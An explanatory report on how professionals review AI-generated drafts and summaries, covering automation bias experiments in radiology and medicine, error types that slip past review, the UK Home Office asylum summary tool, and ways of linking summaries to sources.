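They also gave a current model a draft containing errors, together with its source, and the model corrected all the errors in each of 15 runs. A participant who can paste both documents into a second AI might therefore score perfectly without checking anything. An online experiment that does not prevent this may partly measure the second AI's performance.

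The most obvious distortion is the error rate. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was wrong on eight of the 16 each participant saw. A participant who always followed it would have scored 50%, slightly worse than participants did unaided, but about 86% on ordinary reviews. The participants' reluctance to follow the AI therefore did little harm in the experiment but would have lowered their accuracy considerably outside it. Shi and colleagues also raised the error rate, without planting errors, by keeping only sets of items on which a screening model scored below 70%.

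A high error rate should also make participants much more willing to reject what they read. If half the statements are false instead of one in fifty, the first term of the threshold is 1 instead of 49. Because of this and the tendency to miss rare errors, people catch a larger share of errors in seeded tests than in daily work.

Participants also check more when they expect errors. They have a reason to check if they know the study is about AI advice or if the researchers have warned them about mistakes, but the anaesthetist reading her fortieth correct summary has no such reason.

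Low stakes probably have the opposite effect. The hotel-review participants earned 12 cents for each right answer on top of a fixed payment, and their mistakes harmed nobody. An anaesthetist treating a patient has far more reason to check, although she may also have less time. Because some of these distortions raise a seeded catch rate and others lower it, the rate can't be taken as either an upper or a lower limit on performance at work.

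Seeded errors are more dependable for comparing two versions of a summary, such as one with links and one without, because both groups face the same artificial conditions. Even so, if links reassure people only when they already think errors are rare, an experiment with an error on every page will miss that effect. Planting errors in live work would be more realistic but has its own risks.

### Why easier measures mislead

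Organisations rarely have a catch rate, but they often have trust surveys, edit logs and approval figures. None of these can replace it.

Trust can stay the same while behaviour changes. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 in the group that saw only the advice and 4.40 in the group that also saw the influential words. A trust survey alone would not have shown that the second group took up good advice about a third more often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent research on AI-assisted decisions, separates measures of trust, reliance and appropriate reliance, and reports clear gaps in how studies measure them.

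Edit counts at least record behaviour. They are common in research on AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 such studies. But the size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. The anaesthetist could rewrite six sentences in her own style and leave in place the apixaban error, which might take only a couple of words to correct. Missing facts are a particular problem because a reviewer who does not notice that the 2011 chart is absent makes no edit to add it.

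Approval rates are the weakest of the three measures. Suppose reviewers in three hospitals each approve 950 of 1,000 summaries and reject only faulty ones.

| | Faulty summaries | Faulty summaries rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 50 | 50 | 95% | 100% |
| Hospital 2 | 100 | 50 | 95% | 50% |
| Hospital 3 | 500 | 50 | 95% | 10% |

A manager who saw only the approvals could not tell these hospitals apart, and might think a rise to 99% meant the software had improved when the reviewers had stopped reading. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed on average two thirds of the AI-drafted patient messages that contained errors. An approval log would have counted each missed draft as a success.

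## How experts respond when the AI is wrong

Many of the participants who accepted an AI's errors in earlier experiments were students or paid online workers. Experts might do better, since they have seen more cases and can compare the AI's opinion with their own. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice. Experience usually helped, but the protection ranged from almost complete to slight. Some experts also gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than they were.

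### Experience in radiology

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

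When the AI's suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, and the most experienced 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for the least experienced and 45.5% for the most experienced.

Every rating came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares bad advice with good advice and cannot show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides some of that missing comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers were much less likely to rate the scan as unremarkable, but very experienced readers were not swayed. Each experience group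 had only three readers.

A third experiment used written cases, which are closer to an AI summary than images are. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was right in half the readings and badly wrong in the rest. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

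| Study and measure | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings, right → wrong suggestion | 79.7% → 19.8% | 81.3% → 24.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Aneurysm study: scans rated unremarkable, no AI → false alarm | 63.3% → 23.3% | 60.0% → 46.7% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct next step for the patient, right → wrong estimate | 77.3% → 45.3% | – | 90.7% → 89.3% |

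The early residents did worst when the patient had cancer and the AI's estimate was wrong. They chose the right next step 48% of the time in these cases, compared with 92% when the estimate was right.

Experience helps in every row of the table, but it cannot fully explain the results. The senior residents were still trainees, yet wrong advice hardly affected them, while the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment lost almost 37 points. The kind of error may explain much of this difference. The wrong risk estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right ones, and the report beside them described the findings in words. A resident who knew what those words implied could see the conflict at once. Radiologists have to interpret a mammogram before they can see that it conflicts with the AI's suggestion, and the suggestion can influence their interpretation.

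The residents' ratings of the AI support this explanation. Senior residents gave its right estimates a median confidence of five out of five and its wrong ones a median of one. Early residents' medians were four and three, so they barely distinguished right estimates from wrong ones. Many early residents lacked the knowledge to disagree with the AI. Even when its estimate was right, they put only 44% of the cancers in the correct BI-RADS group.

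### Training in the AI's weaknesses

Doctors may need to know more about AI as well as medicine. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models. The course covered what the models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

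The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

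Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participating physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment.

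These averages probably understate how much reading an error lowered a physician's score, because only three of the flawed group's six recommendations contained errors. If the other three cases were unaffected, the average loss on the flawed cases was 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost an average of roughly 40 points on each flawed case.

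The course may have reduced automation bias without eliminating it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without ChatGPT. Physicians scored worse with flawed recommendations than with good ones, but they might have scored no better with no recommendations. A later trial from Lahore, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warnings could reduce automation bias.

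A shorter course had a similar limitation with beginners. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a diagnosis with a chatbot. The chatbot helped most where the students were weakest, but they did not reliably recognize whether its influence was helpful or harmful.

### Experts doing their own work

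Other researchers have found much less automation bias in experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The review then looked at who had taken part.

Five of the studies that found the bias had paid online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training but gave them work unlike their own, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. Among studies where experts did a task from their own job, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no reason to review the AI's recommendations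 properly.

That is a useful warning about online experiments, but the evidence for it is weak. The survey compares studies that also differed in their tasks, interfaces and AI systems, and its subgroups of five, two and three add up to ten studies, although it reports nine with the bias. Doing familiar work probably helps, but it doesn't make experts immune. Rating mammograms is familiar work for radiologists, and wrong suggestions still made even the most experienced ones in Dratsch's experiment much less accurate.

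A large trial in two Chinese hospitals tested something closer to an AI summary. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, had a chatbot interview patients before they saw a specialist. The chatbot then wrote a report with the patient's history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial involved 111 specialists and 2,069 patients, about a third of whom did not use the chatbot. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report before the patient came in.

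If the doctors had been copying the chatbot's reports, their notes should have looked different from notes on patients without a report. Tao and colleagues trained a program to tell the two kinds of note apart, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text.

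The trial doesn't support such a strong conclusion about whether reviewers catch errors. The reports agreed with the doctors' notes on about two thirds of histories and diagnoses and contradicted them in fewer than 6% of cases. In the remaining cases, the doctor had left that part of the note blank. When a report is right, a doctor who copies it may write the same thing as a doctor who reaches the same conclusion independently, so copying would be hard to detect. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial didn't measure how often doctors catch them.

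Unlike many reviewers, the specialists also had the advantage of seeing the patient moments after reading the report. An anaesthetist who meets the man with the hip fracture can ask whether he still takes apixaban. If she has only the file, she won't see anything that contradicts the summary unless she finds the March letter.

### Experts who gain little from a better AI

Experts can follow an AI too readily, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave one too little weight. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. For some estimates, the radiologists also saw the predictions of an image-reading AI, for some the patient's clinical history, for some both, and for some neither. The researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

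The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. They did better when its predictions were confident and worse when its predictions were uncertain. Seeing the predictions also improved the radiologists' estimates when they were uncertain themselves, but made their estimates worse when they were confident.

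To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

Agarwal and colleagues compare the weight a radiologist gives the AI's evidence, b, with the weight she gives her own reading, d. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would give both a weight of 1, and would judge the strength of the AI's evidence in light of what she had already seen. The researchers call it automation bias when b is greater than d, and "automation neglect" when b is smaller. The radiologists showed automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from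 the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how these two mistakes interact. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI's prediction, taken alone, would triple the odds. But it is based largely on the same shadow, so it should raise her odds only to 5 to 1.

| How she combines the evidence | Final odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 5 to 1 | 83% |
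| Full weight to the AI, as if independent | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Half weight to the AI (b = 0.5), as if independent | 6.9 to 1 | 87% |

In the last row she gives the AI too little weight but is still overconfident, because she has counted the shadow twice. In the model, underweighting the AI only loses some of its benefit, whereas double counting can make a radiologist worse than she would be alone. An expert can easily make the same mistake with a summary. If a badly worded clinic letter misleads both the summariser and the anaesthetist, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

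Physicians have also failed to benefit from a language model that outperformed them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine with and without GPT-4. Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), reports that the doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%.

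Overconfidence may be one reason. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which lay participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Their response to the AI was about right in itself, but they were too sure of their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so people can work less because of the AI and still give its predictions too little weight. It is unclear whether the same explanation holds for radiologists, because the chest X-ray study traced the problem mainly to the weight they gave the AI.

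The most skilled people's performance can even suffer the most. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of older software that marked suspicious areas for the reader. When readers used the software, the share of cancers found rose by 1.6 percentage points among those worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue and fell by 14.5 points among the six best readers. One possible reason is that the best readers would often have found the cancers the software left unmarked if they had worked without it, so they had more correct detections to lose.

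### Advice from a machine or a colleague

Experts might accept a wrong answer from anyone, not just from AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10 and then chose their own grade. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an algorithm had.

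The grade was always wrong, and the teachers could easily work that out because a list beside the work marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if a colleague had given the harsh one and 1.6 points if an algorithm had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, their distance from the fair grade was 0.3 points (22%) larger with the algorithm. When the grade was too lenient, the source made no significant difference.

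The AI label therefore made experts less likely to correct one kind of error. But most of the remaining error had nothing to do with the label. The original grade was three points too low, and even teachers who thought a colleague had given it left an average gap of almost 1.5 points. They had trouble overruling an existing grade, whatever its source. Roy and colleagues describe a similar result from Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians human-written advice and told some of them that it came from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate whether or not they thought an AI had written it.

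Teaching experience did not change the effect of the AI label in the grading experiment. The effect of harsh AI grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between some of these groups were uncertain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took the algorithm's harshness as a sign of competence. This explanation has weaker support than the main result because the teachers answered the questions about competence only after grading, and on average they rated the algorithm as less able than a human colleague.

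### Why the results differ

Expertise protects a reviewer mainly when it lets her see that the AI is wrong. The senior residents could see that a risk estimate was misplaced, but an ambiguous image gives a reviewer less basis for disagreeing. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes a pathology system that improved overall performance but misled its users on hard cases. Difficulty doesn't explain every error, however, because many of the teachers left the grade too low even with the answer in front of them.

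Whether experts should defer to the AI also depends on whether it is more accurate than they are. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. Deferring to the AI whenever they disagree will then improve her accuracy on average only if the AI is right more than 80% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | AI right, expert wrong | Expert right, AI wrong | How often the AI is right when they disagree |
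|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% of questions | 4% of questions | 83% |
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 70% | 14% | 24% | 37% |

With the most accurate AI in the table, an expert who always deferred would improve from 80% to 95%, but she would also accept every one of the AI's errors. In a study that plants errors and counts only those, it would be fair to call her over-reliant. In a study that measures performance across all cases, like the chest X-ray experiment, it would also be fair to say that an expert who deferred less and scored below 95% had not deferred enough.

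As in the hotel-review experiment, a high error rate can make a sensible habit harmful. In the mammography experiment, the AI made ten correct suggestions in a row, then was right on 28 of the last 40 images, or 70%. An AI with 70% accuracy would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time, so the radiologists had some reason to overestimate it. In the trial of AI-trained physicians, half the recommendations in the flawed group contained errors, far more than those physicians would have expected from ordinary use.

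In real screening programmes, where nobody plants errors, experts with AI have often done better than experts without it. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The AI's help outweighed the harm from its mistakes, but the result does not show that the radiologists caught those mistakes.

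The order of work may matter too. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied more on an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had an AI suggestion for every mammogram, which may help explain why so many followed the AI's suggestions. But Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order in which radiologists worked with and without AI affected the quality of their diagnoses. Their test mainly concerned practice and memory, so it doesn't settle whether forming their own judgement first protects experts from relying too much on AI.

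Low stakes may also explain some of the errors. The teachers' only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey, so they had little reason to get a grade exactly right. But the chest radiologists were all practising professionals, and some could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, yet as a group they did no better with a good AI's help. In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests that people show less automation bias when they feel accountable for their own decisions. Accountability might make experts check more, but it would not by itself teach them how much to rely on the AI.

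Long use of AI could also weaken the skill that allows an expert to notice its errors. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. A comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes, such as a change in patients.

Experience helps the anaesthetist catch some errors more than others. It would help her notice an impossible dose, or ask why a patient with an irregular heartbeat is taking no blood thinner. But she can't know from experience whether this particular man stopped his apixaban in March, because both answers are medically plausible. She would have to check his records or ask him.

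## Which errors in AI summaries get past professional review

Whether a reviewer notices an error depends partly on where she would have to look for the evidence against it. Summaries contain three main kinds of error, and the hip patient's page could have all three.

| Error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition: a statement with no basis in the file | "Heart scan normal in June", when nobody did a scan | Knowing the patient, or searching the whole file and finding no scan |
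| Distortion: a real fact, reported wrongly | Apixaban "stopped" in March, when the cardiologist halved the dose | Comparing the sentence closely with the right letter |
| Omission: an important fact left out | The 2011 chart with three failed attempts to place a breathing tube | Reading the file, or looking for earlier anaesthetics without being prompted |

Distortions include wrong dates, a missing "not", a remark attributed to the wrong person and an abbreviation spelled out as the wrong term. A faulty citation is a separate problem, because a link can point to the wrong page even when the sentence beside it is true.

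Only someone who knows the case can easily spot an unsupported addition in a summary. A doctor who has just treated a child knows whether anyone put on a splint, but an anaesthetist who wasn't there can only check by searching the file.

### Additions and wrong expansions

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department that measured how often doctors corrected two of these errors. The researchers assigned each of 153 children who were going home either a discharge document that staff assembled from a standard template or one drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The final analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

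Doctors removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly (27%). If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a single careless doctor could have missed several errors, which would make both figures less certain.

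Wrongly expanded abbreviations are probably hard to notice because they look ordinary. Suppose the hip patient's file contains "MS", meaning mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve that can make a spinal anaesthetic dangerous. If the summary has "multiple sclerosis" instead, the anaesthetist sees a familiar diagnosis where she expects one. Even a doctor who knows the patient may miss the error, because she already knows what the abbreviation meant.

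Some of the paediatric doctors may also have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it was harmless. Assessors found no discrepancy with serious consequences in any of the 117 final records, and families in the two groups understood their instructions about equally well. These results are reassuring, but 58 AI-assisted records are too few to rule out serious errors in as many as one record in 20.

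The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, yet 16 of the 22 wrong expansions were still there.

The overall catch rate also depends on which errors the model makes. The doctors caught 24 of the 44 errors of both types, or 55%. If a better model stopped inventing facts but still misread abbreviations, the catch rate would fall to 27% even if the doctors reviewed as before, although fewer errors would reach the final records (16 instead of 20).

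Summaries can misdate events in a similar way. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one-sentence summaries of patients' histories for emergency doctors. At first the model often presented past events as part of the current visit, so the researchers added examples written by physicians to its instructions. Because a misdated event really is in the patient's file, a quick check seems to confirm the summary.

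Well-written summaries aren't necessarily accurate either. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* describes a comparison of AI and physician discharge summaries for 100 hospital stays. The AI's narratives were more coherent than the physicians' but also more likely to contain errors, though the errors had low potential for harm.

### Facts the draft leaves out

Researchers know much less about how often reviewers notice omissions. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) came close to measuring this. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without AI. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

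The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one invented fact, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. All six had already written their own note on the case, which must have made the error easier to catch.

Song and colleagues checked whether the notes that physicians wrote without AI included the facts that the AI had omitted. In 21 of 36 notes, they did not, and the researchers concluded that the omitted facts were probably minor. That is plausible, but doctors sometimes leave out important facts too, and the other 15 notes did include the omitted fact. If a physician who recorded a fact unaided then failed to add it to the AI draft, the draft caused an omission error. The study gives no catch rate for omissions because the researchers checked the edited notes for the splint but not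 for the missing facts.

It shows what kind of editing the physicians did. Three other doctors rated the notes out of five without knowing how each had been produced.

| | Written without AI | AI draft | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. The differences were small, and the raters often disagreed about correctness. Still, the pattern suggests that physicians mostly trimmed the existing text, which is unlikely to reveal omissions.

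Some facts are lost when the source documents are selected, before the model writes anything. Golchini and colleagues let GPT-4o choose from up to seven documents, the latest note of each type from the patient's most recent hospital admission. The model used about half of those available. With this setup, the 2011 anaesthetic chart would never have reached the model, and the anaesthetist could not tell this unless the summary listed its source documents.

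Doctors' own summaries are an imperfect standard. In Golchini's study, 21 emergency physicians compared the AI's sentences with ones that doctors had written for the same 99 visits. They rated the AI's higher for completeness, at 3.69 out of five against 3.25, and for accuracy, at 4.18 against 3.40. But they judged both against the same notes, so something the original doctor had learned at the bedside and not recorded there could have looked like a mistake.

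### Faulty replies to patients

The simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians missed two thirds of faulty drafts on average, included both distortions and omissions. Twenty practising primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four faulty drafts:

- One contained a misspelled medicine name.
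- One gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with each error, so the catch rate was between 25% and 35% whether the fault was a wrong detail or a missing warning. None of the four errors was an invented event like the splint. The doctors and tasks differ too much for a close comparison with the paediatric trial, but these rates are much nearer to its 27% for wrong expansions than to its 82% for unsupported additions.

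The ketoacidosis case is the most worrying. The child had textbook signs of the condition, but only five doctors flagged the draft reply's failure to address it, even though they had to check the draft against only a single message rather than a 340-page file.

For each faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of doctors sent it without edits, while at least 65% missed the error. At least a fifth must therefore have edited the draft without correcting the error.

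In ordinary work, fewer of these errors may reach patients, because doctors ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received. Correcting a draft can also take more effort than the draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details gave physicians more to edit. Neither finding shows how often doctors catch the errors in the drafts they use.

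### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses AI summaries in asylum decisions, where a missed error could send someone back to persecution. Caseworkers decide claims partly from interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses a transcript into a short document, and a separate tool searches the ministry's policy information on other countries.

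The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the summaries in two eight-week phases in 2024. Up to 60 caseworkers used the summaries and 15 worked without them. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The caseworkers logged their own times.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and withdrew 9% for inaccuracies or missing information. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said the lack of references limited the time they saved. Only 42% of survey respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information.

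Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion in both. The Home Office concluded that the tool appeared neither to improve nor to harm decision quality.

This result could not show over-reliance, because the specialists had already withdrawn the summaries they knew to be faulty. A caseworker who never opened the transcript and one who checked every line would both do well with an accurate summary, so distinguishing them would have required summaries with known errors.

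Even if caseworkers had received the faulty 9% of summaries, a small sample of decisions might have shown no effect. Suppose they had missed two thirds of the faults, as the doctors did with patient messages, and made a wrong decision after a third of those misses. The errors would have led to wrong decisions in 0.09 × 0.67 × 0.33, or about 2%, of cases. That is roughly seven of the 334 cases that caseworkers logged with the tool, and assessors reviewed only a sample.

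The evaluators asked about over-reliance in 11 interviews, and no interviewee thought the summary had influenced their decisions. But people's own reports of such influence are unreliable, as the participants in *First Impressions* showed.

The tool went into general use in April 2026. The minister responsible said in a written answer to Parliament that caseworkers could not use it to decide a claim and had to read all the evidence first (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026).

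Critics doubt that this requirement is compatible with the time saved. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, notes that the 23 minutes came from reviewing the transcript and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This is a little too strong, because a caseworker who already knows the outline of a claim may read the same pages faster, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But the published evaluation includes no measure of how much of each transcript caseworkers read, so the question remains open.

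Reading the transcript is also different from checking the summary against it. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for the tools' suspension, says that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the source material. A caseworker could read all 50 pages with the summary's version of events in mind and still miss a date that differs from the one in the summary.

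In the pilot, specialists read every summary before caseworkers did. Caseworkers lost that protection after the rollout, and specialists now check only a small sample. According to Illingworth, they had checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The figures come from the Home Office's reply to a freedom of information request about quality assurance after deployment, published on the website WhatDoTheyKnow. Summaries that fail or raise concerns get a second review, and 30 of the 56 reviewed again failed it.

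*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates that 0.3% of summaries were checked between April and July. The report is by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tools. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, but Illingworth reached a similar share from the department's monthly caseload. If the estimate is accurate and the sample is representative, the tool produced about 15,000 summaries in four months that would have failed the check. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Few people bother with voluntary reporting, so caseworkers may have noticed more errors than they reported, but seven reports give no sign that they were finding thousands.

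The pilot's 9% and the later 22% come from checks that used different standards, although Open Rights Group presents the change as an increase. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to withdraw a summary. In the later checks, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores two or lower for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on this does not make it fail. The 22% may therefore not include all summaries with serious omissions, and caseworkers may also find these omissions the hardest errors to notice.

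The claimant gave the interview and so would be the best person to spot an omission, but the Home Office neither tells claimants about the summary nor shows it to them. In March 2026, before the rollout, barristers argued that this was probably unlawful in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group. They also warned that a caseworker who relied on a summary might fail to consider relevant evidence or base a decision on a material error of fact, and that either could open the decision to legal challenge. They noted that caseworkers could not trace a summary's statements back to the transcript, and found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material. Norris stated that requirement a month later. The opinion is a legal argument about risks, and no court has endorsed it.

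Outsiders have had little chance to examine the evidence. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information in Britain, upheld the Home Office's refusal to release material on the pilot's evaluation (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). In October the independent borders inspector was considering inspecting the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office has promised updated evaluations. It could run the test that the pilot left out by giving caseworkers the 45 failed summaries, along with transcripts from closed cases, and counting how many of the errors they find.

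## How a summary is linked to its sources, and how the links fail

The Home Office's pilot summaries did not include references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for the passage behind it. A link would take her straight to the passage, but how the software made the link would affect what she could conclude from it, because some systems choose a source before writing a sentence and others look for one afterwards.

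### Three ways to attach a citation

Many systems retrieve passages and then write from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering* describes the usual set-up. The software cuts the documents into chunks and represents each chunk as a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have similar numbers. It picks the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's and gives them to the model. The model writes an answer and labels each sentence with the chunks it cites. If the software accepts only the labels of retrieved chunks, every link leads to a real source that the model was given, but the passage may not support the sentence.

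Other systems write a sentence first, then search for passages that resemble it and attach the best match. Some also correct the text. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes one, RARR, which searches for evidence on a model's output and edits whatever the evidence does not support. Without that step, a link shows only that a search found a real passage on a similar subject. For the false sentence about apixaban, the best match would probably be the cardiologist's March letter, which has the right drug and month but only halves the dose.

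A third method extracts quotations and composes the text from them. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a model first copies out the passages worth including, word for word. The software looks for each passage in the documents and discards any it cannot find. The model then sorts the remaining passages into groups, one for each planned sentence, and writes the sentences one at a time. Each group becomes the citation for its sentence. The link guarantees that the quoted words are in the document and that the model received them as material for that sentence. The model could still misreport them, for instance by quoting "reduce apixaban" and writing "stopped apixaban".

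Quoting first makes links much quicker to check. Slobodkin and colleagues compared it with a method that cites whole documents, using Google's Gemini model for both. In a question-answering task, quoting first cut the average cited text per sentence from 2,153 tokens (words or parts of words) to 65, and people verified the facts in less than half the time. In an automatic test, the citations supported 78.7% of sentences, up from 49.8%. In summaries of several documents, however, support fell from 88.7% to 79.5%. A whole article is more likely than a short extract to contain the support, even if a reader would struggle to find it.

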